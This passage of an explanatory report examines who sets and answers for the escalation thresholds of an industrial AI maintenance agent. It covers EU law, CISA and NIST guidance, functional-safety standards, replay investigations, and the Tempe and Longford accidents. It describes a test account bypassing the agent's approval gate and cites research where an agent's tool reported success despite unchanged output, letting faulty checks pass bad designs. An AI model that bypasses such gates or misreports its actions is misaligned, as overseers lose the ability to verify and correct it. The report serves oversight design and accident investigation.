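The new requirements must reflect Article 14 and several duties of providers, such as quality management and incident reporting. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. Unless it goes further, the duty to appoint competent overseers with authority may not apply to an employer whose machine has an AI safety function, and the employer's duties will come mainly from general workplace safety law.

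The Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, more than a year and a half before the deadline for the added AI requirements. It already contains rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. Suppose a camera system learns to recognise hands near a metal press and stops the press when a hand comes too close. These rules would apply:

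- An independent body has to assess the learning safety component before the manufacturer sells it.
- The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine, as it learns, nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- The press must not act beyond its defined task and range of movement.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
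- The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for one year.

Suppose the camera stops the press when a hand is within 30 centimetres. Under the rule about limits, if reducing that distance to 10 centimetres could lead to an injury, the factory can't make the change to keep false stops from slowing production, and the software can't learn to make it. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned only before delivery and no longer changes.

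These rules do not cover the pump agent, which schedules inspections and performs no machine safety function. The temperature limit that stops the pumps is fixed. If a manufacturer replaced it with a limit that a model learned from past failures, the rules could apply to that new protective component, but still not to the agent.

### Guidance from CISA and partner agencies

The December 2025 guidance by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies covers AI in operational technology generally, so it is relevant to the pump plant as well as utilities. The agencies go beyond the AI Act by recommending that companies set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits.

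For the pump agent, the non-AI system is the ordinary inspection calendar. Suppose the plant suspends all deferrals and returns to that calendar if technicians find four or more wrong deferrals among the last 500. If 0.2% of the agent's deferrals are wrong, which the 99.8% threshold allows, a batch of 500 has about a 2% chance of triggering the switch. If the error rate rises to 1%, the chance is about 74%.

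But 500 deferrals take 25 weeks, and the plant learns the results even later. With an error rate of 1%, it could expect five seized bearings in that time, at a cost of €250,000. A fallback threshold based on outcomes is therefore too slow to use alone. The plant also needs quick signals, such as the share of missing vibration readings, disagreement between two sensors or a sudden increase in proposed deferrals. CISA gives a similar example of a statistical check for outliers in an AI system's predictions of equipment downtime.

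Falling back works only if the plant can still run without the agent, which requires a current inspection calendar and enough technicians to follow it. If the company has cut the maintenance crew because the agent defers half the inspections, returning to the calendar will create a backlog. CISA warns that staff can also lose the manual skills they need when an AI system fails.

CISA treats human intervention differently for AI that advises and AI that acts on the process. A plant can handle recommendations through its existing change management. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the process to decide when a person must step in, but it doesn't recommend specific values.

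The pump agent doesn't fully fit either group. It can act without approval, but it changes a work schedule rather than a valve setting, so the plant usually has days to notice a mistake. The plant should use that time. A daily list of new deferrals would take little effort and give the maintenance engineer a chance to intervene.

CISA also wants each company to define the roles of its own staff, the AI manufacturer, the supplier of its industrial equipment and the integrator, partly to avoid confusion about responsibility after a safety incident. Its list of key people includes the chief executive, the head of information security, experts in industrial and IT systems, and cybersecurity teams. It does not separately name functional safety engineers, who deal with protective systems such as the pump plant's temperature trip. A plant that follows the list literally could therefore leave out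 the person best placed to decide which inspections the agent may never defer.

The guidance also contains the sentence "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't identify which human is responsible, so it could be the chief executive, the integrator or the engineer on shift.

CISA advises plants to use their contracts to make suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also advises plants to secure the right to turn AI features on or off themselves. Under the disclosure clause, a supplier that discovers a calibration error at one customer would have to warn the others.

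The agencies state that their document imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing legal duties. Two companies can still make parts of it binding between them by writing those parts into a contract.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. TechInformed reports that the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. According to a passage quoted in TinyFish's newsletter article *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until testing methods mature.

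For the pump plant, this would mean starting with parts orders, where mistakes are cheap. Deferrals could follow later. They are also reversible, but only until the bearing fails, so the plant would have to treat a deferral on a fast-wearing pump as nearly irreversible. The preference for containment also conflicts somewhat with the cost rule, which counts a euro lost to needless reviews the same as a euro lost to a seized bearing. A plant that follows the guidance would require reviews more often than it would under the cost rule while its estimate of the agent's error rate is still uncertain.

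### NIST's framework and its critical-infrastructure profile

CISA refers plants to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of outcomes for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Several of these outcomes are relevant to escalation. An organisation should decide and document how much risk it will tolerate, define its processes for human oversight, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that performs badly.

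A NIST profile applies this general framework to a particular sector or use. The profile for critical infrastructure is therefore voluntary, like the framework itself. The framework leaves risk tolerance to be set by each organisation and by the rules that apply to that organisation. In the pump plant, the cost estimates behind the deferral threshold would belong in the documented risk tolerance.

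### Functional-safety and human-oversight standards

Standards for safety instrumented systems are much more precise than the guidance on AI. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, these are the permitted probabilities of failure when the function is needed:

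| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A supplier would mislead its customers by advertising an agent that is right 99.8% of the time as SIL 2, even though a 0.2% failure rate looks like SIL 2. A SIL claim covers a complete safety function, including its sensor, logic and valve, and the failure figure is only one part of that claim. The standards also set requirements for design, testing, software development and maintenance. The agent's 99.8% was measured on a set of past cases and may not hold if the cases change.

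IEC 61511 also requires a company to identify the people, departments or organisations responsible for each phase of a safety system's life, and to make sure they are competent. The company must specify the limits at which the system acts, and must analyse and authorise any modification before making it. The standard lets the company decide whether the safety engineer, the operations manager or a contractor fills each role.

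The pump agent is not a safety instrumented system, so a plant doesn't have to set its confidence threshold in this way. But the agent could weaken such a system by deferring the regular tests of the temperature sensors that trip the pumps. If an undetected sensor fault is equally likely to start at any time, doubling the test interval roughly doubles the average probability that the sensor is faulty when the pump needs it. A safety function's calculated probability of failure could then rise from 0.6%, which is within SIL 2, to about 1.2%, which is only SIL 1. The plant should therefore put all such tests on the list of work that the agent may never defer.

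These standards were not written for modern AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in software for SIL 2 and above, but gives no method for approving a learned model. CISA noted in December 2025 that most international technical standards for AI fit IT systems better than industrial systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

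The standards bodies ISO and IEC have two projects that are meant to fill parts of this gap. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers functional safety and AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight of AI. Both were still in development in 2025. A plant that wants to cite either in a contract should check for a published edition and name it, because draft requirements can change before publication. ISO/IEC 42105 is designed as guidance, so even the published text would not by itself oblige a plant to set any particular threshold.

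### Who has to set the value

| Instrument | Party bound | What it contains on thresholds or escalation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Effective oversight, including the ability to override and stop; no values | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Competent overseers with authority, monitoring, logs; no values | Binding from the same dates |
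| AI Act, Article 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or makes another system high-risk | A provider's duties; no explicit rule on thresholds | Binding from the same dates |
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | Limits of safety functions; no hazardous changes by operators or learning software | Binding from January 2027; further AI requirements due by August 2028 |
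| December 2025 guidance by CISA and partners | Nobody; addressed to owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, points for human intervention | Voluntary |
| May 2026 guidance on agents | Nobody; addressed to government, critical infrastructure and industry | Low-risk tasks first, limited access | Voluntary |
| NIST framework and critical-infrastructure profile | Nobody | Framework: documented risk tolerance and responsibility for switching AI off | Voluntary |
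| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Companies that adopt them or have to follow them | Specified limits, responsible people, authorised changes for safety systems | Voluntary in themselves; contracts, laws or regulators can require them |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 and ISO/IEC 42105 | Companies that choose or agree to apply them | Functional safety of AI; guidance on human oversight | Voluntary in themselves |

Only the Machinery Regulation makes a particular party, the manufacturer, responsible for setting limits, and it does so only for safety functions. IEC 61511 requires a company to identify who is responsible for each phase but doesn't specify who that should be. The AI Act requires the deployer to appoint overseers, who may have had no part in setting the threshold. CISA and NIST recommend clear roles and let each organisation decide who fills them.

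For the pump agent at the chemical plant, none of these instruments specifies whether the supplier, the integrator or the operations manager chooses the deferral threshold. If the US process-safety rule applies and the plant treats the threshold as part of its inspection procedures, the plant has to authorise a change to the threshold before making it, but still decides who signs the authorisation.

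## How an investigation finds which setting failed

Suppose the pump agent deferred an inspection and the bearing seized three weeks later. Before anyone can decide who should answer for the damage, investigators have to find out which part of the decision went wrong. The cause may be a number that someone entered months earlier and nobody on shift has seen.

### Where a gated decision can fail

| Failure | Example in the pump plant | Evidence that points to it |
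|---|---|---|
| Bad data | A vibration sensor reads too low | A handheld meter or the removed bearing contradicts the historian |
| Wrong model output | The agent rates a worn bearing as good, although the readings are correct | An engineer reads the same data differently, and the agent repeats the mistake in similar cases |
| Badly chosen threshold | 90% for deferrals, when the costs imply 99.8% | The cost estimates on file don't support the value |
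| Wrong decay parameter | A half-life of 90 days instead of 30 | The decision changes when the investigator restores the old value |
| Escalation that reached nobody | The message goes to an engineer who is on leave | The message has no delivery or opening time |
| Reviewer's error | The engineer approves a bad deferral | A recorded approval, with the evidence the engineer saw |
| Bypassed gate | A test account writes directly to the maintenance system | The schedule changed, but the gate recorded no decision |
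| Needed action held too long | An order for a new bearing waits for approval | The hold lasted longer than the plant could afford |

An investigator can shorten this list by looking up the gate's decision. If the inspection moved and the gate has no record of it, something probably bypassed the gate. If the gate allowed the deferral, the likely causes are the data, the model's output, a threshold or a decay parameter. If the gate escalated the case, the investigator checks the delivery record and the reply.

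The investigation may also find that no setting failed. A plant that accepts 99.8% accuracy accepts two wrong deferrals in every 1,000, or about two a year at 20 deferrals a week. One seized bearing can't show whether the agent is less accurate than that, so the investigator also has to check how similar deferrals turned out.

Harm from a delay is easy to overlook because it involves no wrong action. Say the agent rightly proposes ordering a bearing, delivery takes 14 days, and the old bearing fails on day 20. An immediate order would arrive in time, but if the gate holds the order for ten days, the part arrives on day 24 and the pump stands idle for four days. Any hold longer than six days would have led to lost production, so the investigator needs to know when the hold began, when it ended and when the part was needed.

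### Rerunning the decision with one setting changed

A replay test shows whether a particular setting made a difference:

1. The investigator collects the inputs, settings and model output from the day of the decision.
2. The software reruns the case unchanged. If it doesn't reproduce the recorded decision, the record is incomplete or something other than the gate made the decision.
3. The investigator restores one setting to its last approved value, reruns the case and notes the result.
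4. The investigator puts that setting back and repeats the test with the next one.

In the hypothetical bearing failure, a technician inspects the bearing and the agent stores the assessment with a weight of 0.95. Ten days later, the agent defers the next inspection by five weeks with 99.9% confidence, above the 99.8% threshold. The plant also requires the case to go to the maintenance engineer if the stored assessment's weight is below 0.80. On that day, the weight's half-life is set to 90 days, although the plant originally approved 30.

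| Setting changed in the rerun | Assessment on day 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (half-life of 90 days) | 0.88 | The deferral runs |
| Half-life of 30 days | 0.75 | The case goes to the engineer |
| Half-life of 45 days | 0.81 | The deferral runs |
| Minimum of 0.90 instead of 0.80 | 0.88 | The case goes to the engineer |
| A different recipient for escalations | 0.88 | The deferral runs, because the gate asks nobody |

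The change from 30 to 90 days let the agent defer the inspection without asking. Raising the minimum to 0.90 would also have prevented the deferral, but the plant had approved 0.80. Almost any setting would have prevented it if strict enough, so the most informative reruns use values that the plant had approved.

The plant's approval table allows half-lives of 15 to 45 days, so 90 days was outside the permitted range. But the 45-day rerun shows that staying within the range would not necessarily have protected the bearing, because any value above about 40 days would also have let this deferral through. A 14-day limit on the age of assessments would not have helped on day 10 either.

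The next questions are who made the change and who approved it. If the plant approved the change after a full review, the investigator should examine the technical basis for that decision. If the integrator changed the value without approval, the investigator should ask why the integrator's account had permission to do so. A supplier's update may also have restored a default, in which case the person who made the change may only have clicked "install". In the last two cases, the IT department's nightly comparison should have found the mismatch, so the investigator also needs to find out why it didn't or why nobody acted on it.

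### What a rerun cannot settle

The gate's arithmetic gives the same result every time, but a language model may not. If the investigator changes the half-life and reruns the model, a different answer could come from the new setting or from chance. The investigator should therefore rerun the gate on the saved model output first, then run the model many times with each setting. If the model proposes the deferral in 45 of 60 reruns with the long half-life and in 42 of 60 with the short one, the half-life probably had little effect on what the model proposed. Even if none of 60 reruns produced a deferral, the chance of one could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. These reruns require the original model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

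Changing one setting at a time can miss two faults if either alone would have caused the failure. For example, an update might have lengthened the half-life and made silence count as consent, in a week when both the engineer and the operations manager were away. If the investigator restores only the half-life, the case goes to two people who don't answer, and the deferral goes ahead because their silence counts as consent. Restoring only the rule about silence changes nothing, because the case never reaches either of them. The inspection stays on the schedule only if the investigator restores both settings. With eight settings, there are 28 pairs to test as well as the eight single changes.

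If two faults were both necessary for the failure, correcting either one prevents it in the rerun. Both are therefore causes, but the rerun doesn't show how to divide responsibility between them.

A rerun also can't show what a reviewer would have done. With a 30-day half-life, the maintenance engineer would have received the case but might have approved the deferral. If engineers approve half of the wrong deferrals they see, the shorter half-life would have had about an even chance of saving the bearing. Asking the engineer afterwards won't help much, because the engineer will already know that the bearing seized. The plant could instead remove the outcome from the case, mix it with a dozen others and give the set to engineers who haven't heard about the failure.

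A rerun uses the recorded readings even if they are wrong. If the sensor drifted, the software will reproduce the bad decision exactly, and investigators will need independent evidence, such as the removed bearing, to find the cause.

### Why a tool's success message is not enough

The records may also be wrong about what the agent did. When an agent moves an inspection, the maintenance system may return "success" because it saved the work order, even though the job never appeared on the technicians' list. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in engineering design. For example, an agent told to widen a cooling channel may get a success message from the design software even though the saved file still has the old width.

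In one experiment, a language-model agent received 96 design tasks to carry out with real design and simulation software. The agent entered 49 results in the official design record, and a checking script passed 48 of them. Eighteen of the 49 results were mounting brackets. The script passed 17 of these, although the stored data for all 18 stated that the bracket's mounting interface had not been preserved.

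Two mistakes hid the problem. The software between the design tool and the gate always reported that the interface matched, whatever the tool had recorded. The checking script then used the distance a hole had moved as its distance from the edge of the plate. According to the stored data, each of these brackets had a hole centred on or just beyond the plate's edge, although the rules required at least 4 mm of metal between the hole and the edge.

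Wang and colleagues then ran their own replay test, feeding the 18 stored records and one sound bracket through a corrected version of the connecting software. The gate blocked all 18 and passed the sound one. This is good evidence that the faulty connection mattered, but they did not run the agent again or measure the finished shapes for this test.

Another of their experiments shows how a replay can mislead. In three cases, the researchers replaced a bracket's hole positions with the intended ones and reran the evaluation. The software then allowed the brackets, although the recorded parts still had only 2.8 mm of metal at the edge. Similarly, if the pump plant replaces a bad vibration reading with a good one, it learns what the agent would have done with good data but learns nothing about the actual bearing.

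A replay of existing settings can also fail to reveal that a check is missing. In a later test, the gate accepted a part with channels 2.4 mm wide when the required width was 1.6 mm, because it checked the number of channels and the wall thickness but not the channel width.

A gate that applies strict checks can hold up sound proposals when data is missing. In a simulation where each of four required observations had a 20% chance of being unavailable, the gate held 55.5% of the sound proposals, though it released them once the data came back. When the researchers made the gate treat missing data as a pass, it allowed 48 of 200 dangerous proposals. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the gate held a proposal because of a violation or because data was missing.

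Evidence for the framework as a whole is limited. The framework blocked all 29 hazardous cases in one test set, but the cases and the rules shared assumptions. The result therefore shows that the software followed its specification, but not how often it would catch a new fault. The work used small prototypes and a few kinds of parts, and the code and data are not public.

### The records an investigator needs

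Every test above depends on records that the plant has to save at the time of the decision.

| Record | What to save | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Every value and version, with the person who changed it, the person who approved it and the dates | Whether the live values were the approved ones |
| Model and prompt | The exact versions, and any setting that controls randomness | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
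| Inputs | Each reading or note, its source, the time of the observation and the weight the agent gave it | Whether the data were wrong or too old |
| Agent's output | The proposal, the stated confidence and the reasons | Whether the model or the gate made the mistake |
| Gate's decision | The result of each condition, the outcome and the start and end of any hold | Which condition let the action through or delayed it |
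| Escalation | The recipient, and the times of sending, delivery and opening | Whether the case reached a person in time |
| Reviewer's reply | The person, the time, the answer, the reason and the evidence on the screen | Whether the reviewer could have known better |
| Actual effect | The technicians' job list, read back after the change | Whether the action did what the agent intended |
| Result | The condition of the bearing at the next inspection or failure | Whether the decision was right |

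The delivery record has to come from the system that received the message, because a line that reads "escalation sent" doesn't prove that the message arrived, just as a tool's success message doesn't prove that the action took effect.

The plant should save a copy of the inputs themselves, not just a link to the historian, where someone may later compress or correct the readings. Neither the agent nor the person who changes its settings should be able to edit these records. The plant also has to keep them longer than a mistake can stay hidden. For a seal that starts leaking after a year, the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be too short.

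### The Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

The public record of one road accident is detailed enough to follow a case of this kind almost second by second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

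The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. This is the sequence of events in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
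| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Discarding them resembles setting a decay parameter to cut the weight of old data to zero immediately.

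Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If the software could still avoid the crash within its limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

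In the terms used for the pump agent, a threshold triggered a hold, and the escalation rule relied on a person the system had not messaged. When the alert came, there was almost no time left to act on it.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber therefore removed one layer of protection without fully replacing it.

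### What the Tempe reruns show

Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, with a real car and a dummy, also found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

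Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things since the crash, including how the software tracked people and how it braked, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered.

The NTSB did not report a rerun with only the one-second delay removed, but its description of the design suggests that this change alone would probably not have prevented the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the crash within its limits. Without the delay, it would have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown at that point, instead of 0.2 seconds before impact. If Uber had also allowed hard braking to reduce the impact, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph from 43 mph in the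 time left, because the software limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Uber later removed the delay, allowed such braking and raised the limit.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators found that Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

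The company had made such inattention more likely to cause harm. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

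The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against overreliance on automation as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak state oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages from an accident.

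### Charges against the operator and none against Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The decision on whether to charge the company criminally went to Sheila Polk, a neighbouring county's prosecutor, because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, as she explained in a letter of 4 March (Polk, 2019). Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. Her office gave no further explanation, the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted.

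Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

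Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of the account of her phone use. They said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. One of them told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

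## Who answers for the harm: plant operator, supplier or the person on shift

After the Tempe crash, the employee behind the wheel got a criminal sentence and the company reached a settlement. It is hard to say who was held accountable, because "accountable" can mean at least four things.

Suppose the pump agent proposes deferring the inspection of a solvent pump. The maintenance engineer approves the deferral, the seal fails two weeks later, and burning solvent injures a technician.

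| Kind of accountability | What it involves | Who might face it here |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | Showing what happened and why | The integrator, who knows how the agent weighted an old inspection note |
| Discipline at work | A warning, a transfer or dismissal | The maintenance engineer, who approved the deferral |
| Regulatory or criminal penalty | A fine or a sentence | The company that runs the plant, if it neglected its safety duties |
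| Compensation | Money for the injury and other losses | An accident insurer, and perhaps the agent's supplier |

A plant can discipline its own staff but not a supplier's programmer, however serious the programmer's mistake. Discipline should require that someone was careless, though compensation often doesn't. If the two are confused, an integrator who expects to be punished for an honest explanation will explain less.

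Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, holds the business that uses the agent responsible and recommends a named owner for every agent. Kuntz is an executive at Augmentir, which sells such agents, and cites no court case. It is unclear whether any court had decided a case about an industrial AI agent by late 2026. Older accidents are therefore the best guide. A public inquiry, a coroner and several courts examined the accident at Longford.

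### The Longford explosion

Esso Australia processed natural gas at three plants in Longford, Victoria. The oldest, Gas Plant 1, used circulating oil to absorb heavier substances from the gas. When hot, the same oil also kept several vessels warm.

On the morning of 25 September 1998, the pumps that circulated the hot oil stopped. Jim Ward, the control-room operator, asked a colleague outside to restart them, but several attempts failed. Without hot oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100 °C cooled to about −48 °C, and its steel became brittle. Shortly after noon, staff apparently restarted a pump. Hot oil reached the cold exchanger, which cracked and released a cloud of gas. Peter Wilson and John Lowery died, eight others were injured, and Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

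*An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) reports that Esso blamed the whole accident on its operators' errors and denied that any organisational failure contributed. In its final submission to the Royal Commission, the state's public inquiry, the company singled out Ward and claimed that he "just waited" for others to investigate, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (1999). The article, a partisan source that sided with the workers, also reports that the plant's operators held a sit-in and demanded that Esso give Ward and another operator, Ron Rawson, their former jobs back.

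The Royal Commission reached a different conclusion. The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, quote its report at length on three points:

- **Training:** Neither the operators nor their supervisors knew that losing the oil flow was dangerous. The Commission attributed this directly to poor training, and found no current procedure for dealing with the problem.
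- **Hazard review:** Esso had budgeted for a hazard and operability study of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out. Such a study asks systematically what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too low. The Commission found it "inconceivable" that it would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident.
- **Alarms:** Many alarms were active at any one time, operators had come to see them as a nuisance, and nothing marked the critical ones.

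The missing study also weakened a smaller risk assessment that Esso had carried out in 1994. That assessment left out process hazards because the full study was due the following year.

An alarm at 8:20 a.m. warned that the oil pumps had shut down because of low flow, and Ward apparently ignored it. The Commission thought the lack of alarm priorities might explain this and noted that he had no procedure to follow, but it also observed that operators knew it was risky to run a plant in alarm for long. Bob Weiss, a technical expert to the inquiry, wrote in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) that the Commission exonerated the operators and supervisors. That is a fair summary of where it placed responsibility, but the Commission did criticise some of what they did.

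At its later trial, Esso formally admitted that it had not trained its staff for these hazards and had no written procedures for them. A jury convicted it of 11 safety offences. The judge fined it A$2 million, including the maximum of A$250,000 each for failing to identify hazards at Gas Plant 1 and failing to train employees about them. The judge said the events were "the responsibility of Esso; no one else".

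### Why each party found a different cause

Hopkins shows that the parties at the inquiry chose the causes that suited their aims. Esso wanted to avoid blame, so it pointed to the operators. The Insurance Council of Australia wanted to recover its members' payouts, so it pointed to negligence by Esso. Victoria's main union body wanted to prevent another accident and could influence the government but not Esso, so it pointed to weak regulation. The Commissioners emphasised failures in training and procedures, which most directly made Esso liable under the state's safety law.

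In Hopkins's analysis, something is a cause if the accident would probably not have happened without it. By this test, the operators' mistakes, the missing study and the government's failure to require companies to show that they had controlled their hazards were all causes.

The replay test for the pump agent has the same limitation. It can show that a 90-day half-life allowed a deferral, but an insurer can use that result to blame the integrator, and a regulator can use it to blame the plant's management. Anyone reading an accident report on an agent should therefore check who commissioned the report and which kind of accountability that party had in mind.

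### Blame on the person nearest the machine

Elish (2019) calls what Esso's operators faced a "moral crumple zone". A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in one of the critical tanks, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed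 it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects to accounts that ignore the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Suppose the pump plant's maintenance engineer has 20 hours each month to answer the 585 escalations from the earlier example, or about two minutes per case. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of the 90 wrong actions among them will approve four or five wrong ones a month, or 54 a year, so one bad approval is not evidence of carelessness.

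A fairer test is to give other qualified engineers the same cases at the same pace. If they miss about as many, replacing the engineer won't make the plant safer, and the manager who set the 20 hours bears more of the responsibility. Being a crumple zone doesn't excuse everything, however. If the log shows that the engineer approved 200 cases in five minutes without opening any of them, and had never told anyone that the workload was impossible, some discipline may be reasonable. The manager who could see the same log and did nothing would still share the responsibility.

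*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged the roles of a human user, an AI and, in some versions, its developer. When the story included the developer, participants rated the user's role lower but hardly changed their view of the AI. They judged a developer who ignored safety tests for profit much like one who never ran any. How people assign blame may differ from how they should, but these results suggest that an accident report that leaves out the staffing decision will make the engineer look guiltier.

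### The responsibility gap

Another worry is that nobody deserves the blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over what an agent does.

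One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each outcome. Nobody at the pump plant can say which deferrals will go wrong, but about two a year can be expected to, and someone decided to run the agent anyway. Kuntz makes the related point that people choose an agent's data, limits and oversight long before anything goes wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that investigators can still locate a fault if they have a detailed enough record of what each agent was supposed to do, and that evidence of negligent operating policies could shift the blame. It concedes that in a system of many agents, the chain of responsibility may have no single end.

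Matthias now looks to companies too. Closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, the philosopher told The Irish Times (2023).

There is hardly any responsibility gap for the engineer with 585 cases to review, because the plant operator can predict roughly how many wrong actions an overloaded reviewer will approve, and a manager can reduce that number.

A harder case is an engineer who approves the 99.8% threshold in good faith, with the required record of error-free deferrals, a sound cost estimate and a second signature. The next year, one of the two expected errors injures someone. If the plant had reasonably judged that no injury could follow, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and in that sense Matthias is right. But the plant still owes an explanation, and the injured person can still receive compensation because the law can require payment without fault.

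An engineer who approved a threshold in good faith can't rely on that approval indefinitely. If technicians find three wrong deferrals among the next 200, the agent is probably less accurate than the engineer believed, since an agent with 99.8% accuracy would make three or more errors in 200 deferrals less than 1% of the time. An engineer who sees this result and keeps the threshold is making a new decision, with weaker evidence to support it than the original approval had.

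Gaps in responsibility also existed before AI. In 1995, a Victorian court acquitted A C Hatrick Chemicals of manslaughter after an explosion at its plant killed one worker. A plant manager and an engineer each bore some responsibility, but neither had been criminally negligent, and the judge ruled that the court could not add their faults together. That gap came from the rules on corporate guilt, and legislators could close it. Victoria created a separate offence of workplace manslaughter in 2020.

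### Compensation under the new EU product rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. For the burned technician, a claim against the agent's supplier would involve these steps:

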